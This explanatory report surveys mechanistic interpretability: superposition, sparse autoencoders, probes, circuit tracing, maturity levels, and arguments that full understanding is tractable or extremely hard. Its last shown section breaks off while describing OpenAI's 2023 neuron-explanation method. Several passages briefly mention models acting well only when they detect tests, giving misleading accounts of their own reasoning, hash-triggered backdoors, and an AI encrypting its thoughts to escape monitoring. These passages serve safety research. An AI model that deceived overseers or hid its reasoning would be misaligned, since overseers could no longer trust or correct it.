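# How fast mechanistic interpretability is advancing and when it may mature

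## What mechanistic interpretability is and what it would mean for it to mature

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a trained neural network computes its outputs, by examining and altering its internal parts. Neural networks are the programs behind chatbots, image recognisers and most of what is now called artificial intelligence. Current work mostly concerns large language models, such as ChatGPT and Claude, which produce text roughly a word at a time. Some researchers study the subject out of scientific curiosity, and many do so for safety, since a developer who understood a model's workings could look for dishonesty or other faults before they showed in its behaviour. People disagree about how fast the field is approaching that kind of understanding, partly because they mean different things by it.

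### Why the workings are unknown

A neural network consists of simple units in layers. Each unit multiplies each number it receives from the layer before by a stored number called a weight, adds up the results, and uses the sum to compute the number it passes on. An automatic procedure called training sets the weights by repeatedly adjusting them to bring the network's outputs closer to the ones its developers want. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, point out that developers need to design only the training process, and almost never understand the mechanisms it produces.

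Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, contrasts generative AI with ordinary software in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025). A character in a video game speaks a line because a programmer wrote an instruction for it, and the programmer can explain what the instruction is for. Generative AI systems, in a phrase Amodei borrows from his co-founder Chris Olah, "are grown more than they are built". In Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard to Understand* (2025), Martin Wattenberg, who studies language models at Harvard, made a similar point about tomatoes. A gardener can plant the seed, water it and weed around it, and still have no idea how the plant works.

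Anyone with a copy of a model can read every weight, record every unit's output, and change any of these numbers to see what happens, which no neuroscientist can do with a brain. But the numbers aren't labeled with what they mean. If a unit in the tenth layer outputs 0.8 while the model processes a sentence about cats, the file contains no record of what 0.8 represents, whether the unit has anything to do with cats, or whether the model's answer would change without it.

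Behavioural testing means giving a model many inputs and judging its outputs, without interpreting what happens inside it. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), explains why this falls short. Two models can give identical answers on every test while computing them differently, and one of them may depend on a shortcut that fails on unfamiliar inputs. A model may also behave well during a test because it has detected signs that it is being tested.

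### The basic terms

A *neuron* is one of the units just described, and its *activation* is the number it outputs on a given input. If the activation can be positive or negative, the two sides are called the neuron's poles, and researchers may explain each separately. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) studied the neurons of InceptionV1, a network that classifies photographs, and found that they could understand many of them. One family of neurons responds to curved edges with a radius of about 60 pixels, and each neuron in it responds to a different orientation. The researchers tested this interpretation by rotating an image, and one curve neuron gradually stopped firing as the next in the family started. They also built a substitute for the curve neurons by setting its weights by hand, based on their understanding of the mechanism, and it behaved much like the original.

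Other neurons are *polysemantic*, meaning they respond to several seemingly unrelated things. (A neuron with a single meaning is monosemantic.) One neuron in InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs, and Olah and colleagues could find no subtle property shared by cats and cars that would explain this. Polysemantic neurons also make the connections between neurons harder to analyze. If a neuron with five meanings connects to another neuron with five meanings, that single connection is effectively 25 connections that can't be examined individually.

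A *feature* is a concept or property that a network represents internally, whether in a single neuron or across several. In a toy example from a 2026 overview of the field on the blog Astral Codex Ten, neurons 1 and 2 firing together might mean cat, 1 and 3 chair, and 2 and 3 bread. More generally, researchers treat a layer's activations as the coordinates of a point in a space, and a feature as a direction in that space. If features with directions W₁, W₂, … are present with strengths x₁, x₂, …, the layer's activations are x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ + ….

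The concept of a feature is less clear-cut than the formula. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered three definitions and used one that they admitted was slightly circular. It defines a feature as a property that a large enough network would reliably represent with a dedicated neuron. Barez and colleagues instead require that a feature's activity predict the concept it represents and be causally relevant to that concept. The number of features in a model, and so how much of the model remains unexplained, depends on the definition.

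The best-known explanation of polysemantic neurons is *superposition*, the hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has neurons by letting unrelated features share neurons. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) gives the small example of three colours in a two-dimensional space, where there are too few neurons for each feature to have its own. Elhage and colleagues observed superposition in a tiny network that had to represent five features with two numbers. When the features were usually present, the network kept only the two most important. When each was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it kept all five, as directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

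This sharing makes features interfere with one another. Neighbouring corners of a regular pentagon are 72 degrees apart, so a feature of strength 1 also registers at cos 72°, about 0.31, on each of its neighbours and at about −0.81 on the two far corners. A filter that sets negative and small readings to zero removes this interference. But when two features that are not neighbours occur together, each registers at only 0.19, while the absent feature between them registers at 0.62. The packing therefore works only when features seldom occur together. Most concepts are probably rare enough for this (few sentences mention Dallas). The number of nearly perpendicular directions also grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, so a large network has room for a great many features.

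Whether large networks work this way is less certain. Elhage and colleagues cautioned that it was very unclear what would carry over from their toy networks. Barez and colleagues still call superposition in language models a hypothesis, and cite work in which polysemantic neurons appeared even though there were enough neurons for every feature. In 2026 Nick Cammarata, who co-wrote *Zoom In*, proposed a rival account, recursive generalization, in which a neuron starts with one meaning and gains related ones during training.

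If features do share neurons, researchers need a way to separate them. A *sparse autoencoder* is a second network trained to rewrite a model's activations as a combination of a few features from a large learned list, from which the original activations can be reconstructed. Given the activations 0.8, 0 and 0.35, it might return thousands of entries, all zero except one. A researcher would then look up other texts that make that entry nonzero and find that they are about cats.

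A *probe* is a simple classifier trained to read one property from a model's activations. Astral Codex Ten describes a cat probe, built by averaging the activations over many texts about cats. The average gives a direction, such as (0.8, 0, 0.35), and the probe measures how closely new activations line up with it. Because the researcher picks the concept beforehand, a probe finds only what somebody thought to look for. It also shows only that the information is present, not whether the model uses it.

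A *circuit* is a set of connected internal parts that together carry out a recognisable computation. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced the circuit that Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight commercial model, used to complete "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which together with features for "capital" led to Austin, so the model was not relying only on a memorised sentence. A more direct shortcut ran alongside this chain. When the researchers suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened but the features for naming a capital were largely unaffected. When they replaced the Texas features with California features, taken from the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas, the model answered Sacramento. According to *ADAG* (2026), researchers have since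 found very similar circuitry in Llama 3.1 8B, a model from another developer.

### From 2020 to 2026

People looked inside neural networks long before the field was called mechanistic interpretability. Geoffrey Hinton showed in 1986 that small networks can learn to spread a concept over several units, and by 2014 researchers were visualizing what each layer of an image network detects.

- 2020: Olah and colleagues begin the circuits programme on image models, with single neurons as the main thing to explain.
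- 2022: Elhage and colleagues publish their toy models of superposition, a theory of why so many neurons resist explanation.
- 2023 to 2024: Sparse autoencoders yield readable features, first in an artificially simple model with 512 neurons and then in commercial ones.
- March 2025: Lindsey and colleagues link features into circuits in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a method called circuit tracing.
- 2025: Doubts about sparse autoencoders come to a head, as different teams get different maps of the same model and simpler methods do as well at practical jobs.
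- 2026: New tools put activations into plain English (activation verbalizers and natural language autoencoders) or compute which internal directions push a model towards a given word (the Jacobian lens), and Cammarata disputes the superposition account.

Mechanistic interpretability has changed what it tries to explain, from neurons to features and then to circuits of features, so its findings have not accumulated steadily. By 2026, according to Astral Codex Ten, researchers had given up hope of finding one correct technique. When a field keeps changing its units, it can publish discoveries every year without anyone being able to tell how much is left to explain.

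### Four levels of maturity

"Mature" could describe anything from a useful source of hunches to a full account of a model. The field has no agreed scale, so this report uses four levels, numbered for convenience.

At level 1, researchers use the methods to form hypotheses, which they then need to confirm with other tests. They can identify the internal step that represents Texas and swap it for another, while someone who sees only the outputs knows that the model answers Austin and can only guess why. Lindsey and colleagues claim about this much for their attribution graphs, which are diagrams that trace how features influence one another. The graphs describe a more readable substitute for the model, so researchers need to check every finding on the model itself. The team got satisfying insight from the graphs for only about a quarter of the prompts it tried.

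At level 2, the methods beat behavioural testing on some tasks, so a researcher can use them to learn things about a model that the same time spent questioning it would not reveal. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) gives a promising example. Asked how it had added 36 and 59, Claude described the schoolbook method of carrying the one. The researchers found two parallel paths inside the model, one for the rough size of the sum and one for its last digit, so Claude's own account would have misled them. But one example does not establish level 2, which requires a fair comparison with the best behavioural test on a task that somebody needs done.

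Level 3 is reliable detection of most problems in a model, which would make a clean result meaningful evidence that the model doesn't have them. In another of the Anthropic experiments, Claude claimed to have calculated the cosine of a large number, and the researchers found no trace of any calculation. There may have been none, but their method captures only a fraction of the computation even on short prompts, so it could also have missed one. Level 2 tools have the same limitation when used to look for deception: finding it is informative, but finding none is only weak evidence that it is absent. With level 3 tools, an auditor could give a clean result real weight in deciding whether to release the model.

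Level 4 is a near-complete account of a model, whereas a level 3 audit finds most problems but gives no guarantee about the rest. The most demanding ability Sharkey and colleagues mention in defining what it means to understand a network is using knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour even on arbitrary inputs. Someone who could do that could foresee what the model would do in untested situations and show that it lacks some dangerous capability. Behavioural tests, as Barez and colleagues note, can only confirm that a capability is present.

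A date for "maturity" therefore means little unless it specifies a level. The Dallas experiment is good evidence that interpretability had reached level 1, for some prompts, by March 2025. A month later, Amodei gave 2027 as Anthropic's goal for level 3. Someone who thinks interpretability already works may not disagree with someone who expects it to take decades, if the first means level 1 and the second means level 4. Astral Codex Ten's 2026 view that the tools help "around the edges" and nobody should rely on them fits a field at level 1 or 2.

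Researchers also differ over which level to aim for. Barez and colleagues distinguish a pragmatic approach, which is to build tools for monitoring and steering models now without insisting on full understanding, from an ambitious one, which is to pursue a complete causal account even if that takes a lot of resources. The pragmatic approach could succeed completely without bringing level 4 any closer. A good enough set of probes might even reach level 3 without much understanding.

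### What sets the pace

How quickly the field moves up these levels depends on how hard the problem is, how much effort people put into it, and how much of the work AI systems can take over.

Mechanistic interpretability is difficult partly because models contain so many features and circuits. Amodei reports that Anthropic's researchers found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a mid-sized model, but he thinks even a small model may contain a billion or more, and he expects millions of circuits. Other problems may be harder. Most circuit-finding methods explain how a model arrives at a single word, and Barez and colleagues report that behaviour over a long response remains hard to analyse. They also say that a model may use concepts for which people have no words. If it does, or if the superposition hypothesis is wrong, cataloguing more features would not bring the field much closer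 to level 4.

The effort required is easier to estimate. The Anthropic researchers wrote in 2025 that it took a few hours of human work to understand the circuits behind one prompt of a few dozen words. If each of a million circuits took two hours, cataloguing them all would take two million hours, or about a year's work for a thousand people. This is at best an order-of-magnitude estimate, because tracing a prompt is not the same job as cataloguing a circuit. If cataloguing were the whole problem, a large company could solve it by paying for that work, though only for one model, which might well be out of date by the time the catalogue was finished.

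Automation would change that calculation, and has already begun to. A sparse autoencoder finds features without anyone telling it what to look for, and language models write the labels. People produced the first accounts of the Dallas circuit by interpreting graphs by hand; *ADAG* presents a pipeline that groups the parts of such a graph and describes them automatically. Sharkey and colleagues divide reverse engineering into three steps: taking the network apart, describing what the parts do, and testing whether those descriptions are right. Machines now do much of the first two, but Barez and colleagues think they can do only initial validation in the third, and consider human judgement still essential. If people still have to do the testing, it will limit the pace of progress however fast machines produce descriptions.

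Evidence about one of these factors tells us little about the others. According to Astral Codex Ten, tens of millions of dollars went into the field after the 2023 breakthrough, but that funding did not prevent the doubts of 2025. More staff will speed up work whose steps are already known, but will help much less where researchers are still looking for the right units of analysis. Automation adds labour, but it also adds systems that need explaining, because the AI systems most able to help are likely to be larger and more complicated than the models whose circuits researchers have traced so far.

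## Theoretical arguments that the problem is tractable or extremely hard

How much extra people, money or automation can advance the field depends on whether people can understand trained networks. Much of the debate about this rests on general considerations, such as how training produces networks and how well scientists have understood comparable systems. None of the arguments yields a date for maturity, but some give reasons to expect the work to get easier or harder as it goes on, and a few, if sound, would mean the field can never reach the highest maturity level.

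### Access to every part

Optimists often begin with how easy networks are to study. Their argument goes roughly like this:

1. Scientists find out how a system works by measuring its parts, altering them and repeating the experiment.
2. Biologists can do this only slowly and partially, and have still learned a great deal about living things.
3. Researchers can do it to a neural network quickly and completely.
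4. So networks should be easier to understand than living things.

David Bau, who studies the internals of networks at Northeastern University, illustrates the third premise in a podcast conversation with Yascha Mounk (*David Bau on How—and Whether—Artificial Intelligence Thinks*). He says a neuroscientist can spend five years on a handful of mouse neurons, while a computer scientist can look at billions of signals in a few minutes. Goodfire, a start-up that develops interpretability tools and so has a stake in the matter, adds in *On Optimism for Interpretability* that researchers with enough computing power can run as many controlled experiments as they like. Christopher Potts (2025) gives much the same answer to people who think the field can't succeed in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*. He writes that networks are closed, deterministic systems that people built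 themselves, and that biologists "seem undaunted by their project".

The comparison with biology supports less than it seems to, because biologists have explained many mechanisms but have no near-complete account of any animal's brain. An interpretability field that only matched them would fall well short of level 4. Olah draws a more modest lesson from biology in a talk, *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability*. He compares the job to reverse-engineering the core of the Linux operating system with no prior knowledge of it, and points out that a task can be extremely difficult without being impossible. He suggests understanding portions of a network first and then gradually enlarging them.

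Access alone also can't show that a model never does something. Researchers can record everything that happens in one run, but such a claim covers every possible run. A model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens has 10¹⁰⁰ possible prompts of just 20 tokens, and researchers can record only a tiny fraction of them. To say anything about the rest, they need to know how the model works, which is what they were trying to find out. Bau himself says the challenge is sifting through all the data to make sense of it.

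Even small networks can be hard to explain. A January 2026 post, *AlgZoo*, presented models with fewer than 1,500 parameters (weights and similar stored numbers) that researchers had yet to interpret. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, who work between cognitive science and computer science, call it "folklore" that being able to observe and alter everything in a network gives researchers a shortcut to theories of the mind or to safer products.

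### Structure left by training

Another reason for optimism is that a network's internal parts should reflect some of the world's structure, which people already know a good deal about. The world is full of things that recur, such as trees, cars and rules of grammar. A network that captures these regularities handles new inputs better than one that memorises examples, so training tends to favour it. By contrast, SHA-256, a widely used procedure for computing a fingerprint of a file, was designed to produce fingerprints with no usable pattern, and nobody would expect to find parts inside it that represent things like trees or cars.

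Some findings fit this picture. Goodfire reports recovering a species' place on the tree of life from the activations of Evo 2, a model trained on genomes. Other researchers found that language models represent numbers along helices, which lets them add two numbers by a kind of rotation.

The argument is weakest where it assumes that people will recognise the structure they find. In Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown* (2026), Dean Ball, who now works at OpenAI, imagines a neuron that fires for red sports cars, shotguns, kiwifruit, ceramic tiles and several other things. These seem unrelated until someone notices that Italy produces them all, which people can do because they already have the concept of Italy. They had no ready concept of numbers on a helix, but could understand it once somebody had found it. An unfamiliar concept therefore need not be a permanent obstacle, although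 each one may take research to uncover, and the argument does not show that people can learn them all.

### Recurrence across networks

If networks trained on the same world pick up the same structure, similar features and circuits should appear in many of them. Olah and his colleagues call this universality, and *Zoom In* proposes it as one of three claims on which to build the field. Universality would speed up progress because the estimate of two million hours for a million circuits covered only one model. If 90% of those circuits carried over to the next model, cataloguing that model would take 200,000 more hours, compared with a million if half carried over.

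The evidence is thinner for language models than for image models. Olah wrote in 2023 on the Transformer Circuits Thread, his team's online journal, that extensive superposition had made larger patterns of this kind much harder to discover in language models, so his examples came mostly from vision. Researchers have since found one case of recurrence in language, the Dallas circuit, in a Llama model. But the share of a whole model that carries over can't be inferred from a few matching circuits, and researchers are more likely to notice a match if they already know what to look for. The circuits behind a more capable model's new abilities may also have no counterpart in the old catalogue, and those could easily be the ones a safety team cares about most.

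### Each explanation constrains the rest

Researchers can read the weights that connect neurons, so explaining some neurons gives them evidence about others. If a neuron's main inputs respond to wheels, windscreens and headlights, researchers have good reason to doubt that it detects dogs, even before they look at any photographs. The neurons it feeds into narrow the possibilities further. Cammarata therefore compares the work to a jigsaw or a crossword, in a passage that Zvi Mowshowitz's *I Can See Everything* (2026) quotes. If Cammarata is right, the work speeds up as researchers explain more neurons, and estimates that assume a fixed number of hours per circuit are too pessimistic.

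The strength of the constraints depends on what neurons are like. Cammarata points out in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that, under superposition, researchers would learn almost nothing from which things a neuron groups together, which is one reason the theory made people pessimistic. A vague label also constrains little, and a wrong one may mislead researchers about the neighbouring neurons as well. Crosswords have the further advantage that their setters make sure there is one solution. Cammarata himself calls the idea that this approach might be most of what the field needs highly speculative. Potts, though optimistic, called the essay little more than a hunch and said that it didn't make the underlying problems easier, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), which relayed a report in MIT Technology Review.

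### Gao's case for full reverse engineering

In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Leo Gao of OpenAI defends the most demanding goal, which is to fully understand how networks work. He argues that understanding why a safety method works gives developers warning before it fails on models unlike today's. He compares working without this understanding to fixing broken software by changing settings at random until it runs. These are reasons to want full understanding, but they have no bearing on whether people can achieve it.

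Gao argues that the problem is tractable because researchers can tell better work from worse, which allows the field to improve. They can replace a model's real activations with ones simulated from an explanation and measure how much the model's performance suffers, or disable everything outside a supposed circuit and check whether the behaviour remains. Gao admits that every existing technique scores exactly zero on the strictest tests devised so far, so researchers have to use weaker ones. He takes this as a sign that there is plenty of room to measure progress, though it is also a sign of how far away full understanding was when he wrote.

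In 2022, researchers explained a simple behaviour of a language model with a circuit of over two dozen attention heads, the parts that move information between words. Each head has 64 channels, so the circuit involved more than 1,500 channels, and the explanation left out many of the model's other parts. Gao's team now explains behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons, and a person can often fully understand the result in a day. When the team replaced everything outside a circuit with its average value over the training text, the model still showed the behaviour.

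As Gao says, the two results aren't directly comparable, because his team trained new models designed to have simple circuits, while the 2022 researchers studied a model that wasn't designed that way. He guesses that the technique will extend to existing models. If it doesn't, he hopes for a fully interpretable equivalent of GPT-1, OpenAI's 2018 language model, which might teach researchers enough to build an interpretable GPT-2. GPT-2 is far behind current systems, and Gao acknowledges that full understanding "might not even be possible".

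A commenter on the post thinks the goal isn't possible and considers three versions of it. In the first, a person should be able to answer any question about the model from memory, but models absorb more detail about the world than anyone can remember. In the second, the person can look things up and take as long as necessary. To be certain of an answer, though, they would have to show that no hidden structure elsewhere in the model overturns it, which again requires knowing all the detail. The third version asks only for answers that are much more reliable than those from other methods. The commenter used to be more hopeful about this version, but cites two findings that make it hard to infer a part's role from what happens when it is removed. Other parts of a network sometimes compensate when a researcher disables one, and some attention heads push against the answer the model goes on to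 give. The commenter also finds it unclear why this version should be called ambitious.

### Complex systems and short explanations

Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott reject the whole approach. Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025), in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, argue along these lines:

1. In a complex system, behaviour emerges from countless weak connections between huge numbers of parts.
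2. Scientists don't explain such systems part by part. Meteorologists, for instance, don't trace every molecule in the atmosphere.
3. Large AI models are complex systems of this kind.
4. So a part-by-part explanation that is short enough for a person to grasp will probably leave out much of what matters.

They support the conclusion by comparing the size of a model with that of a paragraph. An advanced model's weights take up terabytes and a paragraph less than a kilobyte, so a paragraph that captured the model would be over a billion times smaller. If that were possible, they suggest, developers could probably have built a far smaller model to begin with. A summary of the main features would be feasible but would leave out the rare and awkward cases, where the risks often lie.

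The argument from size works against the hope of explaining a whole model in a paragraph. It is weaker against explaining one behaviour at a time, or against accepting a very long explanation. Much of a model's size may also go on stored facts, which needn't make its workings hard to explain, just as one sentence can explain how a thousand-page telephone directory works. The main question is whether dangerous behaviour depends on general mechanisms, which may have short descriptions, or on something more like a few unusual stored facts. Hendrycks and Hiscott's remark about rare cases suggests the latter, but they don't show it.

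Skeptics also point to past failures. Saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly drove a decision, barely changed in a 2020 study when researchers set some of the network's layers to random values. A neuron in the language model BERT seemed to have a clear meaning until researchers tried a different collection of sentences. In 2023 a DeepMind team spent months on one task in Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, and the parts it identified did worse when the format of the task changed slightly. The Chinchilla case shows how long the work could take, but all three are failures of particular methods, and Gao's simpler circuits came later.

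Hendrycks and Hiscott would rather study patterns of activity across many neurons and use them to monitor and control a model without tracing its mechanisms. Hendrycks has worked on this approach. If it succeeds, developers may get much of the safety benefit without mechanistic interpretability ever maturing.

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, has expressed a similar doubt. In an October 2024 talk, which Xataka's *El miedo a la IA nace de nuestra incapacidad* quotes in Spanish, he said that for fundamental reasons he didn't expect people ever to interpret what happens inside neural networks, although they might get some interesting clues. He placed his hopes in AI that reaches its answers through interpretable steps. His remark is an expert's judgement, without premises that anyone could check. Like Gao's approach, his alternative would change what developers build so that there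 is less to decipher afterwards.

### Predicting an agent without running it

Some sceptics think that detailed knowledge of a model's internals wouldn't let anyone predict its behaviour, even in principle. Astronomers can calculate where the Earth will be in a million years, but ecosystems are often computationally irreducible, meaning that the only way to learn what they will do is to let them run. The sceptics argue that an AI agent that deals with people, websites and other agents is more like an ecosystem than a planet, so the most efficient way to predict it is to run it in the environment where it will work. This argument also undermines Potts's description of networks as closed systems, because an agent at work interacts with the outside world even if its network is closed.

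Even if all this is true, it rules out only predicting exactly what a model will do without doing similar calculations. Nobody can predict a strong chess program's every move that way, but a programmer who reads the code may be able to establish that it never makes an illegal move. Finding out whether a model has learned to deceive its users, as an auditor would like to do, is more like checking for illegal moves than predicting every move.

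Irreducible systems can still contain much order. In Conway's Game of Life, the squares of a grid switch on and off by simple rules, and in general nobody can predict where a pattern will end up without working through the steps. But stable and repeating shapes appear often, and a program called Hashlife exploits them to skip enormous numbers of steps. If training on a structured world leaves structure in a network, researchers may find similar shortcuts for many of the network's behaviours, though probably not all.

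### Rival circuits and intractable searches

A small invented network shows two further difficulties. It receives four prompts, one for each combination of language (French or German) and topic (food or travel). Four middle units respond to French, German, food and travel respectively. An output unit switches on if any of them does, so it is on for all four prompts.

One researcher disables the food and travel units, sees that the output stays on every time, and concludes that the network recognises two languages. A colleague disables the French and German units, gets the same result, and concludes that it recognises two topics. Their circuits share no units, yet each fits the observed behaviour perfectly. Given an Italian recipe, the first researcher expects the output to stay off, while the colleague correctly expects it to switch on. But the colleague would also expect it to stay off for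 a German text on chess, and it would switch on.

Something similar can happen in real models. Claude 3.5 Haiku had two routes to "Austin", and teams mapping the same model got different results, according to Astral Codex Ten. The best reply is to use stricter tests. Gao wants circuits that are necessary as well as sufficient, and in the invented network only the full set of four units passes both tests. The output stays on when the researchers keep only those four, and goes off for every prompt when they remove all four. Testing new prompts, such as the Italian recipe, also helps. A mathematician commenting on Gao's post raised a possible problem that more testing might not fix: researchers could find a valid explanation for every small region of a model's inputs and still have none that holds across all of them.

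The same network shows why finding circuits can be hard for a computer. Suppose a researcher wants the smallest set of middle units that keeps the output on for every prompt. With four units there are 16 sets to try, but with 100 there are about 10³⁰. Finding the smallest set is a form of the set cover problem, which is NP-hard. No method can solve every case efficiently unless P equals NP, which most experts believe is false. Theorists have proved comparable results for other versions of circuit-finding.

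Such a proof concerns the worst case. If the conjecture is true, the proof rules out a fast method that is guaranteed to work on every network. The networks people actually train could still be much easier, just as engineers who check chip designs routinely solve large examples of problems that are NP-hard in general. A circuit close to the smallest may also be good enough. For set cover with 1,000 prompts, repeatedly adding the unit that covers the most remaining prompts gives a set at most about eight times as large as necessary, although some other problems are hard even to approximate.

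The worst case matters more if someone, or the model itself, has a reason to hide something. A developer could make a model misbehave only when the SHA-256 hash of the prompt matches a stored value. An auditor with full access might find the comparison but have no practical way to work out which prompt triggers the misbehavior. Another commenter on Gao's post worries that an AI might encrypt its thoughts. Ordinary training gives no obvious reason to expect such elaborate concealment, so the typical case is probably a better guide to today's models than to a future model that is trying to avoid detection.

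### The unexplained remainder

If researchers had explained 97% of the neurons in a network of 1.6 million, 48,000 would remain unexplained. That percentage is plausible, since Cammarata estimates that about 2–4% of neuron poles in Qwen3-32B, an open language model, are not yet understood. The safety question is whether the unexplained neurons could produce dangerous behaviour.

Gao's simplest circuits need about six parts each, so 48,000 neurons would be enough for about 8,000 circuits of that size. An ordinary network would probably need more neurons for each behaviour, but even at a hundred each, 48,000 would be enough for 480 behaviours.

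The chance that every neuron in a dangerous mechanism is unexplained depends on whether the unexplained 3% are a random sample. An optimist can argue that if the mechanism used six neurons scattered at random, the chance that all six were unexplained would be 0.03⁶, or about one in 1.4 billion. But researchers usually explain a neuron by looking at the inputs that activate it, so a mechanism that seldom operates is likely to be among the last they explain. If each of its six neurons had an even chance of being unexplained, independently of the others, the chance that all six were would be one in 64, and it would be higher still if they tended to go unexplained together.

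Explaining individual neurons may not be enough, either. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind points out, in Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* (2026), that a neuron which recognises pointed objects could be part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with one for socks. The explained neurons in this example form about 1.2 trillion pairs, and even more groups of three or more. According to *Media Monitor*, Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that works on the theory of AI safety, estimates that less than 0.01% of top models' inner workings is understood. His figure and Cammarata's do not necessarily conflict, because knowing what a neuron responds to falls far short of knowing how the model uses it.

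Some proposals call for examining a model's features until none remains that could hide something. In *Charbel Raphael and Lucius discuss interpretability*, an online debate, Charbel objects that listing every type of feature is a very poorly specified procedure. Olah, quoted by Ball, raises the deeper worry that a large part of a network may be "effectively unobservable dark matter". In that case, researchers might not even know how large that part was.

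A more practical response is to switch off the unexplained neurons. If the model still works well, its developer can release it without them, so they can't do any harm. If it gets much worse, the explained neurons contributed less to its performance than the 97% figure suggested. This approach doesn't address Nanda's combinations of explained neurons.

### Which maturity levels the arguments affect

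Access supports level 1 most directly, because researchers who can alter any part of a model can test their hypotheses about it. It makes level 2 plausible but doesn't establish it, since behavioural testers can also rerun a model as often as they like. Potts acknowledges that OpenAI noticed and fixed GPT-4o's extreme flattery without any publicly known help from mechanistic analysis, and in August 2025 he still couldn't point to a safety success story for interpretability. To judge a model's risk in the near term, he would rely mainly on large teams trying to make it misbehave, and he sees interpretability as a long-term investment.

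Recurrence and mutual constraint matter more for levels 3 and 4, which require researchers to cover most of a model. If both hold, each explanation should take less work over time, and progress could speed up quite suddenly after looking slow for years.

The limits on compression, prediction and search are mainly obstacles to level 4. A person could accept all of them and still expect the field to reach level 3, much as a doctor can detect most broken bones without a complete theory of the body. Rival circuits are a problem even at level 1, because different hypotheses may pass the same test.

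Level 3 can tolerate 48,000 unexplained neurons as long as faults are no more common in them than elsewhere. General arguments about networks don't settle whether this is true, so researchers will have to check where faults occur in real models.

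## Measurements of how many neurons can be understood

A simple measure of how much of a network researchers understand is the share of its neurons whose meaning a person can state. Published estimates of this share rose from 1.7% in 2023 to about 90% in 2026. Nick Cammarata worked on both estimates, but they come from different tests on different models, so part of the rise may be a change in what counts as success.

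### The neuron that fired for cats and cars

The InceptionV1 neuron that *Zoom In* described as responding to both cats and cars became the standard example of a polysemantic neuron. Researchers call it 4e:55, after its layer and its number within the layer.

*Zoom In* also suggested how such mixtures might arise. The researchers found a neuron that detected cars, and in the next layer the network seemed to spread the car information over a set of neurons that otherwise detected dogs. They thought this let the network keep the information without using a separate neuron for it. Cars and dogs seldom appear in the same part of a photograph, so later neurons could detect a car from an unusual combination of active dog neurons.

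This was one circuit in one image model, and the researchers had to guess which features the network was storing. A more reliable test required a network whose features they already knew.

### Why rare features can share neurons

Elhage and colleagues built such networks in 2022 for their toy models of superposition. Each network receives a list of n feature strengths, x, squeezes it into a smaller list of m numbers, h, and tries to rebuild the original:

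h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

W is a table of weights, Wᵀ is that table with its rows and columns swapped, and b is a list of adjustable constants. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. In the researchers' synthetic data, each feature was absent with a fixed probability, independently of the others, and otherwise had a strength drawn uniformly from between 0 and 1. Training reduced the sum of Iᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)², where Iᵢ is the importance the researchers had assigned to feature i. Afterwards they could read from W which features the network had kept and which of those overlapped.

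In the smallest interesting case, a network has one number in which to store two equally important features. It could use the number for the first feature and always guess the average for the second. Or it could store both as h = x₁ − x₂, reading positive values as the first feature and negative values as the second. When only one feature is present, the network recovers both values exactly. When both are present, say at strengths 0.9 and 0.4, h is 0.5, so the network rebuilds them as 0.5 and 0 and is wrong by 0.4 on each.

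If each feature is present with probability p, both are present p² of the time, and the average squared error is then 1/3. Sharing therefore gives an overall average error of p²/3, while guessing the second feature gives p/3 − p²/4. Sharing has the lower error whenever p is below 4/7, or about 57%. For features present 10% of the time, the error is 0.0033 with sharing and 0.031 with guessing, about nine times as much. For features that are always present, the error is 0.33 with sharing and only 0.083 with guessing, so the network does better to drop one of them.

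Elhage and colleagues found that trained networks switched abruptly between these two strategies as features became rarer. Without the ReLU step, the networks kept only the most important features. In a variant whose stored numbers worked like ordinary neurons, each neuron represented one feature when features were common and several when they were rare.

If large networks behave the same way, their neurons should combine features that seldom occur together, whether or not the features are related, and networks with fewer neurons should do this more. Many ways of combining the features would work almost equally well, so the particular combination in a neuron should tell researchers very little.

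The last of these predictions may not hold for real data, where features can be correlated. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* that researchers have mostly studied superposition with sparse, uncorrelated features. In real photographs, though, features such as whiskers and pointed ears tend to appear together. A network might then do better to overlap related features than unrelated ones, which would make its neurons less arbitrary than the toy model suggests.

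Polysemantic neurons also aren't proof of superposition. The post *Superposition is not "just" neuron polysemanticity* describes three ways they can arise without it. In the simplest, there are two features, a and b, and one neuron outputs a + b while another outputs a − b. Both neurons look polysemantic because they respond to both features, but there are as many neurons as features, so each feature could have had its own. A count of readable neurons therefore can't show whether superposition explains the unreadable ones.

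### OpenAI's count in 2023

Nobody could inspect hundreds of thousands of neurons by hand. In 2023 a team at OpenAI, in a project that Cammarata had started, used the language model GPT-4 to explain the neurons of an older one, GPT-2 XL. For each neuron the procedure had three steps:

1. The researchers gave GPT-4 passages on which the neuron fired strongly, with the activation at each token (a word or piece of a word). GPT-4 wrote a short explanation, such as "words about cats".
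2. They gave GPT-4 the explanation and some passages without the activations. GPT-4 then simulated the neuron by predicting how strongly it would fire at each token.
3. They scored the explanation by the correlation between the simulated activations and the real ones.

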